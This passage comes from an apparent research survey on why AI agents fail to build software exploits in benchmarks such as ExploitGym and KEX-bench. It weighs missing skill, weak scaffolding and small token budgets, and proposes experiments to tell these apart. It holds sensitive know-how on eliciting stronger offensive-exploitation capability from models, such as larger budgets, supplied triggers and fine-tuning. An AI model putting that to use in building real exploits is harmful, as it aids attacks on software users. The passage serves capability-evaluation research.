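
Removing the debugger made almost no difference. A second run of the full scaffold with the stronger model scored 52, so the effects of most other scaffold changes are also hard to distinguish from chance. The biggest loss came from removing the developers' message explaining the patch, which is information about the bug and not part of the scaffold.

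Pu and colleagues read ten successful runs and found that the agent had mostly used the debugger to confirm something it already believed, and that what it saw rarely led it to correct its program. They also examined 13 bugs that the agent never reproduced in any setup, and in eight of these it had misunderstood the bug or understood only part of it. In one case, the agent kept attacking the kind of kernel object that the patch and its message both pointed to, when the memory error was in a related object, and a debugger doesn't help much with a mistake like that.

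These results may not apply to primitives. To crash a kernel, the agent mainly needs to reach the faulty code in the right way, and the error detector reports whether it has succeeded. To build a primitive, the agent also needs to know where things are in memory. In the KEX-bench run where Sonnet 4.6 leaked the kernel's address, it needed the debugger to work out the distance between the one address it could read and the start of the kernel. But Opus 4.6's attack on the Linux firewall code failed even with the same debugger.

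*DebugHarness* (2026) reports that live debugging gave agents a significant advantage in locating and repairing complex memory bugs. A debugger may be more useful for repair than for reproducing a crash from a patch, because repair requires the agent to trace a fault to its cause. None of the three exploit tests repeated its runs without a debugger, which would be the most direct way to find out how much a debugger helps agents build primitives.

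### Whether the scaffold matters more than the model

The strongest case that weak scaffolding holds models back comes from *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), in which a better scaffold more than made up for a weaker model. Its scaffold, PAGENT, guides the model with automatic analysis of the program's source code and of its behaviour while running. CyberGym's own agent based on DeepSeek 3.1 had been one of the worst on that benchmark. With PAGENT, the same model produced at least 53% more working triggers than any of CyberGym's four best agents, some of which used GPT-5 and Claude 4.

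The model also affected the results of this experiment. With the newer DeepSeek 3.2, PAGENT's lead over those agents grew from 53% to 132%, which means the newer model produced about 50% more triggers in the same scaffold. However, PAGENT's task ends at triggering the bug, before building an exploit. The results in Netskope's *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* (2026) also end there. The security company gave a special version of GPT-5.5 debugger output and crash dumps and found several crashes in its own Windows products.

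Exploit scores have varied more with the model than with the scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran four models in Claude Code on ExploitGym, and the number of successes ranged from 4 for GLM-5.1 to 157 for Mythos Preview, though Mythos Preview had some extra instructions. On the 70 KEX-bench results in Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 had no successes, Sonnet 4.6 had 31 and Opus 4.6 had 45. Sonnet 4.6 had 11 fewer successes in OpenCode than in Claude Code, a smaller difference than the 14 between it and Opus 4.6. Lee and Brumley make the same point about ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 had one more code-execution success with Codex, while Mythos Preview had 18 without any such help.

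The models in this comparison differed much more than the scaffolds did, so it is less fair than it looks. Claude Code and OpenCode are both general coding tools, and Jang and colleagues gave them the same debugger and code search, so their comparison can't show what better tools would add. Wang and colleagues say tools made for exploit work might raise success rates in ExploitGym. Moving from Meta's prompt to Naptime was a far bigger change than any change of scaffold in these three tests, and it had a far bigger effect.

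A moderate difference between scaffolds can also change which model looks better. On the same 70 KEX-bench tasks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 31 in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 solved 24 in Codex. A tester who had run Sonnet 4.6 only in OpenCode would have ranked GPT-5.4 higher and might have attributed the difference to skill.

This mistake is most likely with models that ran in only one scaffold. Jang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B only in OpenCode, where Kimi solved two of the 70 and Gemma solved one. A different scaffold might not have helped them much, since Haiku 4.5 solved two in OpenCode and none in Claude Code. But Haiku 4.5 is a different model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also looked incapable in Naptime until someone added a sentence to its prompt.

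## Too few attempts and tokens: the case that tests stop too early

A model with the right skill and good tools can still fail if the tester allows too few tokens per attempt or too few attempts. More of one doesn't always make up for less of the other. If an exploit takes 10 million tokens to build, 100 attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail. If an agent settles on a bad plan early, a longer attempt may only give it more time to pursue that plan, whereas a fresh start might lead to a better one.

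Most of the evidence on longer attempts comes from AISI, which mainly tested agents on security puzzles. ExploitGym and KEX-bench provide less data on budgets, but that data comes from tests on real memory bugs.

### Capability curves

A capability curve plots success rate against budget. To draw one, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. On pass-or-fail tasks, the height of the curve at t tokens is then

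S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

A run that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure if the budget is 10 million and a success if it is 20 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget, provided the agents would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. If the score is still rising with the budget when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agents could achieve with more tokens.

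AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported curves of this kind in March 2026, together with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. In AISI's runs, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

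success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Under this rule, going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps as much as going from 1 to 2 million but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. About 8% of the tasks needed a budget of between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have counted them all as failures. The long runs were fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60.

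*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published by AISI researchers in June, reports results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. However, a score counts as rising in the paper if it gains at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so a model that gained only 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million would qualify. The paper also reuses runs collected for earlier AISI reports, so it isn't independent confirmation of those reports.

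It also found that newer models tended to gain more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks, and solved them in more of their five runs. A test with a small fixed budget is therefore likely to underestimate a newer model's ability by more than an older one's.

### Budgets and the length of a task

An agent's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

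Both ends of the frontier estimate are uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The 2-hour figure seems to describe the trend across frontier models rather than the best of them. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit, so the limited test clearly under-elicited GPT-5.5 on that task.

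AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to show what these models can do. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks and found a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

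A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens and an exploit would take a specialist a 40-hour week. Under the power law, the smallest successful run would then use 26 to 80 million tokens. This is only an illustration, because AISI hasn't tested the relationship on exploits for real software, and the scatter around the trend is large.

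The power law also suggests that a bigger token budget wouldn't fix every failure. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would let an agent take on tasks at least 20 times longer, but the frontier horizon grew only sevenfold. The comparison is loose because the power law uses the success that took the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires an 80% success rate.

### From puzzles to memory bugs

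AISI's capture-the-flag tasks are small and self-contained, and cover areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. An agent that gains from 50 million tokens on these tasks might not gain as much when it has to work out the memory layout of the Linux kernel.

AISI has also tested simulated attacks on whole networks, which need many more steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. No model finished the larger attack, on a simulated company, with a budget below 30 million tokens. These tests show that agents can keep making progress for a long time on a chain of dependent steps, and an exploit also requires such a chain. But most of the steps in the network attacks involve finding machines, stealing passwords and moving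 between computers, not controlling memory.

Some types of task hardly benefit from longer runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, such as when testing an exploit. A finished exploit is easy to check because it either works or doesn't, but the earlier stages are harder to check because a bad write may change memory without any visible effect.

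AISI also didn't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, which made the long runs possible by shortening the record of earlier turns. But AISI saw differences between models with the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a long run must depend partly on the model.

### Two hours and six hours in ExploitGym

ExploitGym is a more direct test, because its agents start with a working trigger and have to build the exploit. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task, with defences off:

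| | Exploits (of 898) | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Average run, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 118 |

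The last column suggests that the time limit affected some models much more than others. It hardly mattered for Opus 4.7, which usually stopped early. GLM-5.1 averaged 118 minutes out of 120, so nearly all its runs must have reached the limit or come very close. It was also the slowest model per call, so it is the most likely to have run out of time with approaches still left to try.

GPT-5.5 reached the time limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The Mythos Preview figure probably understates the limit's effect. Given the model's average of 102 minutes, its runs that neither succeeded nor timed out must have averaged about 109 minutes, so many of them ended shortly before the limit. The equivalent GPT-5.5 runs averaged only about 39 minutes.

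Wang and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 built about 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes and almost none after that. Mythos Preview's total rose steeply for an hour and was still growing well after two hours, with no clear plateau.

This is good evidence that Opus 4.6's runs were not too short. Its average run in the main experiment lasted more than an hour, but it achieved almost nothing after the first half hour. The scaffold probably doesn't explain this, because Mythos Preview used the same one, though with some extra instructions. Mythos Preview's two-hour score, however, clearly understates what it can do.

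Wang and colleagues don't give a six-hour total for each model, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. In the two-hour runs, the seven models together solved 190 different tasks. The six-hour runs added 49 tasks that no model had solved in two hours, for a total of 239. Mythos Preview must have solved most of the 49, because Opus 4.6 solved only about 15 tasks in all. If the six-hour runs started from scratch, part of the gain came from a second attempt rather than from the extra time.

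Cheng and colleagues report that only two models took the six-hour test, both from Anthropic, which ran their trials itself. GPT-5.5 timed out at a higher rate and built the most kernel exploits, so its results over six hours would have been at least as informative.

### What a few failures can rule out

The number of attempts matters because agents don't do the same thing every time. If p is again the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

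pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts.

The same formula shows how little a few failures prove. Suppose an agent has failed n times in a row on one task. A common statistical convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

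p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

The main results of ExploitGym and KEX-bench come from one attempt per task, and one failure is almost no evidence that an agent can't do a task. ExploitBench allows three attempts, but an agent that succeeds more often than it fails can still fail all three. An agent with a 50% chance of success per attempt on each of ExploitBench's 41 bugs would be expected to fail all three attempts on about five of them.

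Failures across many tasks are much stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 never reached code execution in 123 attempts in ExploitBench's plain runs. The same calculation puts its average success rate across the 41 bugs at no more than 2.4%. Opus 4.7 could still have had a good chance on one of the bugs, because a success rate of 60% on one bug and zero on the other 40 would give an average of only 1.5%.

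The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same budget. If every attempt is too short to finish the exploit, p is zero at that length, and 100 failures show only that the agent can't do it in that time.

### Five repeats of KEX-bench

To measure the effect of repetition, Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex five more times on every KEX-bench task, with a PoC each time. It solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks, an average of 40.8%, and 5, 6, 5, 3 and 5 of the 20 Windows tasks, an average of 24%.

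If all tasks on a platform were equally hard, these averages would predict how many tasks the agent should solve at least once in five runs:

- Linux: 25 × (1 − 0.592^5) ≈ 23
- Windows: 20 × (1 − 0.76^5) ≈ 15

The agent actually solved 21 tasks on Linux and 7 on Windows. On Linux, it behaved much as if it had a moderate chance of solving almost every task. It typically solved about 10 tasks in one run but 21 across all five, so it could solve most of the Linux tasks it failed in any one run just by trying again. A test with a single attempt would have counted those tasks as failures.

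The agent solved seven of the 20 Windows tasks at least once, and on those it succeeded in 24 of 35 attempts (69%). It failed all 65 attempts on the other 13, which puts its average success rate across them below about 4.5%. Its rate on any one of those 13 could still be as high as 45%, because it tried each only five times. The agent might have solved a few of them with more attempts, but bad luck can't explain most of the failures.

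The repeats don't show why the agent failed. It may have lacked the skill, its tools for reading compiled Windows code may have been too poor, or 300 calls per attempt may have been too few. The Windows repeats also used a revised prompt with extra operating instructions, so they don't exactly repeat the original test. Because every run included a PoC, the results don't apply to runs where the agent has to find its own trigger.

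### Five failures with 600 calls

Jang and colleagues also tried longer runs on Windows, raising the limit from 300 tool calls to 600 on five tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed in Codex after a lot of effort. One run succeeded, at call 317. The agent had submitted 12 candidates for that task by call 300, and the next one passed. In the other four runs, the agent used all 600 calls and failed, and in two of them it submitted nothing to the verifier after call 300.

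The agent needed only 17 more calls than the old limit allowed, but Jang and colleagues don't attribute its success to the larger budget because other things changed too. The new prompt explicitly told the agent to persist, and the scaffold automatically restarted it if it stopped. The success also came on a fresh attempt, and GPT-5.4's results vary from run to run, so the old prompt with 300 calls might have solved the task on a second try.

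The four failures are somewhat easier to interpret because all the changes should have helped the agent. Doubling the calls, encouraging the agent and restarting it still didn't produce the required write. This is evidence that the budget wasn't just slightly too small for those four tasks, though a much larger one might still have worked. Jang and colleagues chose these runs because the agent had worked hard on them, so they may have been more likely than most failures to benefit from extra calls.

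Few of KEX-bench's failed runs came close to the limit, so a higher limit wouldn't have helped with most of them. Lee and Brumley argue much the same about ExploitBench. Another attempt at the KEX-bench tasks might still have helped.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with a fixed token budget has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, splitting 10 million tokens across ten runs raised the success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it added only 2.8 points.

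Splitting the token budget into ten short runs worked better than one long run only when the total budget was large. The short runs overtook the long one between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, the short runs were too short to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

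*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern on open-ended tasks. Agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and one long run eventually did worse than independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. Human contestants, by contrast, improved at an increasing rate. Both results suggest that an attempt should be long enough for the agent to finish the job, and that any further tokens are better used on new attempts.

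Neither comparison covers exploits, where it probably helps to let each attempt run longer because the stages depend on each other. An agent that starts again has to find the same addresses and arrange memory the same way before it gets back to where it was.

The best data on repeated attempts at real browser bugs comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models the patches for 18 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for an input that crashed only the unpatched version. In 50 trials per bug, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven bugs. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. A single attempt can therefore give a misleading result on more of the bugs for the two weaker models than for Mythos Preview.

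The models then received working triggers and had to write full exploits, with only three trials per bug and 3 million tokens per trial. Mythos Preview exploited eight bugs, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. A model capable of exploiting a bug could still fail three times by chance, and 3 million tokens is close to the limit that AISI considers too low to show what a frontier model can do. The weaker models could score considerably higher with 50 trials of 50 million tokens each.

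In earlier tests on the Firefox 147 crashes, Opus 4.6 produced only two exploits in several hundred attempts. This suggests that more attempts might not help, although each attempt may have been too short.

### Heelan's exploits for QuickJS

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) reports the clearest success with a large budget. Heelan, working alone, built agents on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them a bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. One of his own agents had found the bug, and it had no public exploit. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5.

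Both agents used the bug to read and change the program's memory at will, a step that agents often fail in other tests. Between them, they built more than 40 exploits across six scenarios with different goals and defences. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Most scenarios took less than an hour.

The hardest scenario combined several modern defences with a version of QuickJS that had no functions for using files or the operating system. GPT-5.2 solved it using 50 million tokens in just over three hours. Under the 30-million-token limit Heelan used elsewhere, that run would have counted as a failure. It cost about $50, or about $150 including the other agents running in parallel. Heelan concludes that as the tasks got harder, he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models' ability.

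heise online's *AI and Security* reported that the experiment had caused a stir among security specialists and thought this was justified, because Heelan had published his methods, prompts and tools. But the experiment has no comparison with a small budget, so it doesn't show how many of the exploits actually needed a large one. Since most of them took less than an hour, many probably didn't.

Heelan warns that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox. The ExploitBench results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Opus 4.7, a newer model than either of Heelan's, never got past the V8 sandbox in the plain runs, even though its average run also cost about $30. It had three attempts per bug instead of ten, and the same spending may not buy the same number of tokens. Still, the harder target seems a more likely explanation than the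 length of the runs.

Heelan asked AI companies to use billions of tokens on real targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish the results even if they got no exploits. Finding none would be informative if the token budget was very large. Xiao and colleagues did part of this a few months later. They used real targets and published their costs, but their Firefox runs were a tenth as long as Heelan's.

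### The cost of a success

Since the value of a low success rate depends on the price of a run, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that combines the two, the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, this comes to c / p.

The figures that Wang and colleagues give for ExploitGym make it possible to calculate this for every model except Mythos Preview, whose costs they don't report:

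| | Average cost of a successful run | Average cost of any run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest cost per success, counting failed runs, even though its runs were the most expensive. GLM-5.1's successful runs were the cheapest, but it succeeded so rarely that its cost per success was more than five times GPT-5.5's. These totals include money spent on bugs that nobody can exploit, so an attacker who could recognise and skip such bugs would pay less.

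Opus 4.7 built half as many exploits as Opus 4.6 but at a third of the cost per success, because it gave up quickly. Opus 4.6 spent a lot of money on runs that had stopped making progress. It built nearly all its exploits within 30 minutes, but its average run lasted 67 minutes. If cost is proportional to time, a 30-minute limit would have cut its cost per success from about $1,300 to less than $600 with almost no loss of exploits.

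This is an example of a pattern that AISI and Irregular found in their own tests. The cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. This is sensible for an economical test, but it doesn't show the most a model can do. A larger budget may still solve new tasks at a higher cost, and an attacker who badly wants a particular exploit may be willing to pay it.

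Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, similarly propose comparing security agents at fixed costs instead of by their best results under generous budgets. This makes the comparison between models fairer. It is also more realistic for defenders, who have to pay for every tool call and log search.

Costs rise quickly with harder targets. Xiao and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, without source code, took complete control of Windows through 8 of 21 recently patched kernel bugs for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Opus 4.8 had no successes in the same test, although in several trials it could read and write arbitrary memory and had found where the kernel was. Its cost per exploit therefore can't be calculated. A single success after another 100 trials would change that, but three trials per bug are too few to tell whether it would come.

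Opus 4.7's average price of $436 per exploit applies only to the bugs it solved, all of them in ordinary programs or V8, so it also doesn't mean that an attacker can buy any exploit at that price. The model solved none of the 193 kernel tasks, and more attempts would help there only if it has some chance of solving at least one of them.

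## Experiments that could separate the explanations

To tell the three explanations apart, a tester could take a model that has failed on a bug, change one part of the test and see whether the model then succeeds. Most tests so far were not designed to do this. The table lists seven such changes, for use once the tester has excluded refusals, cheating and bugs that nobody can exploit.

| Change | If skill is missing | If scaffolding is weak | If the budget is too small | What stays unclear |
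|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | A more skilled model succeeds | A model that copes better with a poor scaffold may succeed | A model that uses fewer tokens may succeed | Models also differ in persistence and in which exploits they remember |
| Only the scaffold | No change | Success rises | Little change, unless the new scaffold saves tokens | The scaffold may contain part of the solution, or still lack the right tool |
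| Only tokens | No change | Little change | Success rises if the limit cut runs short | The agent may stop before it uses the extra tokens |
| Only attempts | No change | Little change | Success rises if each attempt has some chance | Every attempt may be too short |
| Hand over a completed earlier stage | Success rises only if the missing skill was in that stage | Success rises if poor tools blocked that stage | Success may rise, because the agent saves tokens | The help may give away part of the next stage |
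| Ask memory questions without tools | Wrong answers | Right answers | Right answers | A short question may be easier than the same problem in a long run |
| Fine-tune on a few examples | Little change on new bugs | Success may rise if training fixes a habit the scaffold should have caught | Little change, unless the model gets more efficient | Training may reveal a skill or teach it |

Changing only the model is easy but gives little evidence about why an agent failed, and the result may hold only in one scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. In ExploitBench, without Lee and Brumley's coaching messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro built sandbox primitives on more bugs than GPT-5.5, but with the messages it did so on far fewer than GPT-5.5. Lost connections may explain part of this reversal.

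A scaffold's effect on one model also may not carry over to the next. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on software tasks range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But better models may not always benefit less from scaffolding. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), Starace predicted that they would on GAIA, but found that the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

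Testers need to use the same bugs when they compare scaffolds or budgets, because the task can affect success far more than the setup does. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers a coding benchmark, found that the task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. A slightly easier set of bugs could therefore hide a scaffold's effect or make it seem to have one. Testers also can't judge the budget by comparing runs that happened to be long or short, because agents in that benchmark wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens in the median failed run as in the median successful run with the same model and scaffold.

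None of the three exploit tests of 2026 includes questions about memory that the model must answer without tools. The most useful questions would probably come from failed runs. A tester could cut off the record of a run just before the write that caused the failure, give the model a correct map of memory and ask which object the write will hit. A wrong answer would be fairly direct evidence of missing skill. A right answer would be weaker evidence that the model has the skill, because in a real run the agent must also notice that it needs to ask what the write will hit.

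### Five changes to one agent

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tried several of these changes on a single agent in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and 36 security puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of the puzzles in one attempt of up to 20 rounds. The researchers then separately varied the number of attempts, the number of rounds, the prompt, the agent's workflow and the model itself.

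More attempts and more rounds both raised the score, with diminishing returns. The agent often wasted extra rounds because it got stuck repeating the same command. The most effective change was letting the model rewrite its task prompt after each failure and try again. This beat the same number of plain retries and used only one extra model call per retry, so most of its advantage came from the scaffold rather than the budget. Less than $36 of computing time could improve the agent's performance by more than 40% over the baseline.

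The agent could already solve more than half of the puzzles, so this experiment shows what helps a fairly capable agent. The same changes may not help an agent that always fails to build a primitive. Its failed runs may all go wrong at the same step, and a model that can't identify why they failed has little useful information to add to the prompt.

### Handing over the trigger

The nearest real case of handing over a completed stage is KEX-bench, where Jang and colleagues ran every task with and without a PoC. The combined results for all 11 pairs of model and scaffold, and for the strongest pair, were:

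| | Without a PoC | With a PoC |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Linux | 34 of 275 | 80 of 275 |
| All pairs, Windows | 3 of 220 | 33 of 220 |
| All pairs, total | 37 of 495 | 113 of 495 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Linux | 14 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Windows | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Given a PoC that triggers the bug, Opus 4.6 built the required primitive on all but two of the Linux kernel tasks. It succeeded on all ten tasks that involved reading or writing heap memory, up from five without a PoC. Jang and colleagues consider heap tasks especially demanding because the agent has to keep the allocator usable while it reaches the target object. A PoC would not have helped much if the model were generally unable to build primitives in the Linux kernel. The overall gain on Linux is unlikely to be due to chance, since McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of at most 0.023 regardless of how the tasks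 solved with and without a PoC overlap.

Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same PoCs as Opus 4.6, in the same scaffold, and solved none of the 45 tasks. Opus 4.6's results must therefore have depended a good deal on its own skill, not only on the PoCs.

But having a trigger can't explain the whole gain. Without a PoC, Opus 4.6 failed 11 Linux tasks, but in seven of those runs it had already crashed the kernel or reached the faulty code. With a PoC, it failed only two tasks in total, so it must have solved at least five of those seven.

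Giving an agent a proof of concept (PoC) may also give it the hard part of the answer, since a PoC often reveals part of the exploit primitive. An agent that has crashed the kernel but can't work out how to arrange memory may succeed once a PoC shows the arrangement. That result would support a narrower form of missing skill, in which the model can use a memory layout but not find one.

A PoC might also help simply because it contains a more reliable trigger than the agent's own, or because it saves enough tool calls for the agent to finish within the limit. The run with a PoC was also a second attempt, so the agent might have done better on some of the five tasks even without it.

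Training data is also a problem, because all the bugs are public and a model may have read about their exploits. Jang and colleagues' verifiers rejected all six attempts to replay old target values, so an agent can't paste in a stored answer. It can still remember the method, and a PoC may help it recall which method fits. Bugs published after a model's training data ends would avoid this problem, but KEX-bench has only one such bug for Opus 4.6 and three for any of the models with a known cutoff date.

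On Windows, Opus 4.6 still failed 12 of the 20 tasks when it was given a PoC. Without one, it crashed the kernel on only five, so it usually failed before it had a trigger. Many of the failures with a PoC probably came after the trigger, as we would expect if the model lacked skill. But the lack of source code on Windows and the different primitive are also possible causes.

A cleaner experiment would separate the trigger from the memory layout and run each task in four versions:

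- with neither;
- with a trigger stripped of any hints about layout;
- with a correct description of the layout but no trigger;
- with both.

If the stripped trigger made no difference but the layout did, the model's weak point would be working out the layout. Testers could use the same approach for later stages. In ExploitBench, they could give the model a working read and write inside the V8 sandbox and ask only for the escape. If models that usually stop at the sandbox still failed, testers could rule out that they had run out of turns on the way there.

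### When two changes work only together

Changing one thing at a time can miss the cause of a failure. A factorial test avoids this by running every combination of the changes. Suppose a tester has a better scaffold and a larger token limit, and gets these invented success rates:

| | Normal token limit | Larger token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 0% | 5% |
| Better scaffold | 2% | 30% |

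If a tester improves the scaffold first, the success rate rises by 2 points, and raising the token limit then adds 28. If the tester raises the token limit first, the success rate rises by 5 points, and improving the scaffold then adds 25. The tester would therefore attribute either 2 or 25 points to the scaffold depending on the order, even though the success rates of the four setups are the same.

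One way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders:

- scaffold: (2 + 25) / 2 = 13.5 points
- tokens: (28 + 5) / 2 = 16.5 points

The two shares add up to the full 30 points. Each share is an average known in game theory as the Shapley value, which is used to divide a joint gain among those who produced it. The method treats both changes alike, so it gives a reasonable summary. But it is a poor guide to which single change to make, because changing only the scaffold would not produce a gain close to 13.5 points.

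The reason the order matters is interaction, which means that the effect of one change depends on whether the tester has made the other. Here the larger token limit is worth 5 points with the plain scaffold and 28 with the better one. The size of the interaction is

30 − 2 − 5 + 0 = 23 points

The averaging splits these 23 points evenly between the scaffold and tokens. The even split is a convention, since all 23 points require both changes.

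An exploit agent could show this pattern if, with the plain scaffold, it loses track of the record before the extra tokens can help. Google's Naptime puzzles had the same pattern on a smaller scale. Averaging over the two orders of adding the scaffold and the extra attempts would split their joint gain of 0.29 equally between them.

An interaction in percentage points can appear even when each change multiplies the success rate by the same factor with or without the other. Suppose the true baseline is 0.33%, which a tester would have about a 72% chance of recording as 0% after 100 runs. The better scaffold then makes success 6 times as likely, the larger token limit makes it 15 times as likely, and both together make it 90 times as likely, which is exactly 6 × 15. This could happen if an agent had to pass two stages to build the exploit, and the scaffold helped with one and the extra tokens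 with the other.

The test also needs many runs. With 20 runs in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 23 points, as large as the interaction. With 100 runs per cell, the margin would be about 10 points.

Larger studies face the same question of who gets the credit. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, splits each score into five parts:

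score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

It then counts the whole interaction as part of the scaffold's share. That is legitimate if the question is how much scaffolds matter in any way, but counting the interaction as part of the model's share instead could make that share much larger with the same data.

An average over many tasks can also hide a scaffold's effect on a particular task. A scaffold that helps with Linux bugs and hurts with V8 bugs could have an average effect near zero. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's average effect. The paper tested safe behaviour, not exploit skill, but the statistical problem is the same.

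### Fine-tuning as a test

If a model fails with every prompt and scaffold, a tester can train it lightly on other bugs and test it again. Success would suggest that the model was close to having the skill, although training can teach a skill as well as reveal one.

Wei and colleagues trained their agent's model for five passes on only 33 of the agent's own successful runs, all from one set of puzzles. The model then did better on a separate set of 36 puzzles, however many attempts they allowed. It had produced the training solutions without help from a stronger model or a person, so the improvement probably came mostly from making existing abilities more reliable.

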